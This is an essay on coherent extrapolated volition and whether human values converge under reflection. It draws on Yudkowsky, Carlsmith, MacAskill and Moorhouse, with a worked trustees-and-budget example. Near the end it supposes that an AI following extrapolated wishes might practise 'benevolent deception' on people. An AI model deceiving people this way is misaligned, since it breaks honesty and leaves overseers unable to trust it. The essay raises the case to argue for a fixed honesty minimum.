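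Asking a person how she currently prefers to reflect may not help, because she may be torn. Asking what she would prefer after ideal reflection is circular, because one first has to know which kind of reflection is ideal. It is also not enough that a procedure leads her to approve of it, because too many procedures would pass that test.

The trustees' weights illustrate the last point, because each network of weights supports its own result. When the trustees averaged their views about who deserves trust, as Lehrer and Wagner proposed, they agreed on weights that also gave the consensus of 0.45. With Ben's changed row, they would agree on weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which give that network's consensus of 0.2.

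Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circularity by working in steps. The AI could work out what definition of wisdom someone would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then what definition that wiser person would choose, and so on until the answer stopped changing. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable answers, and is content with any of them as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But someone still has to judge which outcomes are nice, because an answer can be stable without leading to a nice outcome.

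Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealized selves as possible advisers and take responsibility for choosing how far to follow them. He also allows that many idealizations might agree on some things. For example, if no plausible idealization endorsed torturing cats, he could treat it as a mistake without deciding which idealization was best.

### How much convergence to expect

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for optimism. Some disagreements rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which better information and more thought would remove. Others come from impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks hostile wishes tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up, but hostile wishes don't always cancel. If two equally large groups each wish themselves well and wish the other an equal amount of harm, their wishes sum to zero. With three such groups, each hating both of the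 others, the wishes against every group outweigh those in its favour by two to one.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They argue that present agreement about health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence of such convergence, because these help people achieve almost any goal. For example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support curing diseases, but with far more advanced technology, the first might favour undifferentiated bliss and the second a life full of projects.

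People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement that arose this way might not last if the pressure disappeared.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people have done very little moral reflection so far, comparing them to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only 10 metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

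This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Suppose each round of reflection moves each person's view by an independent random amount, typically 0.01. After 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation of their views is about 1. If each person also moves 1% of the way toward a shared point every round, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.07. Much of the disagreement about convergence is therefore about whether reflection pulls people toward a shared point, which the walking comparison can't settle.

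MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if there are objective moral truths, people may come to believe them but might find them too strange to want to act on them. If there are none, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same detailed view. Even two people who become utilitarians, and so want to maximize total wellbeing, could disagree about which experiences are best, how much weight to give intuitions, or how far to let reflection take them from their original views.

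*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* presents the more hopeful outlook of the AI researcher known as davidad. On this view, AI systems now understand human values and can reflect on themselves well enough that humanity is probably "in the right basin". A basin is a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same place. The experiments on language models lend some support to this claim of start-independence, since groups of identical agents drifted towards a shared opinion from different starting positions. But those experiments don't show that people would endorse that opinion on reflection, or that differently trained systems would share it.

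### Acting on partial agreement

Complete convergence may not be necessary. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on some proposition after ideal reflection. That might be enough for what he calls emergency first aid, even if the AI could not predict any one person's considered view. MacAskill and Moorhouse aim higher, for a future that achieves most of its possible value, and they argue that even small remaining disagreements could prevent it. So one could accept their doubts and still expect enough agreement to prevent a catastrophe.

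With an openness of 0.5, the trustees settle at 0.142, 0.425 and 0.808. If their budget is $1 million, they have at least four ways to proceed.

| Approach | Abroad | At home | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on what all three accept | $142,000 | $192,000 | $667,000 |
| Take the mean | $458,000 | $542,000 | None |
| Take the median | $425,000 | $575,000 | None |
| Leave the whole question open | None | None | $1,000,000 |

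Acting only on the agreed part is closest to CEV. In a later comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that those wishes are certain to cohere. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open. But doing nothing also has consequences. If the undecided $667,000 was meant for a famine, waiting gives Ana, who wanted to spend little abroad, most of what she wanted.

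Aggregation avoids this deadlock, but someone has to choose the formula. The mean and the median differ by $33,000 here. When the opinions are degrees of moral approval instead of dollars, the mean also depends on the scale used to measure approval. Majority voting also risks letting a majority ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in a formula. If Cal cares mainly about spending abroad and Ana mainly about online meetings, each could concede the issue that matters less to them. Similarly, people with conventional values might take the Milky Way while a utilitarian minority took the other reachable galaxies, and both groups could consider this nearly ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a very good future. MacAskill reports that such arguments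 raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

Trade works less well if each side always wants more resources and has its own very specific use for them. Trade also creates opportunities for threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who cares. The terms depend on how much power each party has, what happens if they fail to agree, and when they bargain, so compromise also requires choices about procedure.

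Two proposals rely less on a final agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for AI that supports human flourishing throughout its development and use, with many actors pursuing different goals. It doesn't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and allows values to differ beyond that. It argues that these four things help with almost any goal, and that people can check accuracy and competence now, without knowing what humanity would ultimately want.

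The minimum would also limit what extrapolated wishes could justify. If idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception, an AI following CEV would deceive people, but one bound by the minimum would not. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered building in fixed rights but decided against it because he expected that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. Letting people revise the minimum would make such errors less harmful, but would also let a future majority remove protections that a minority depended on.
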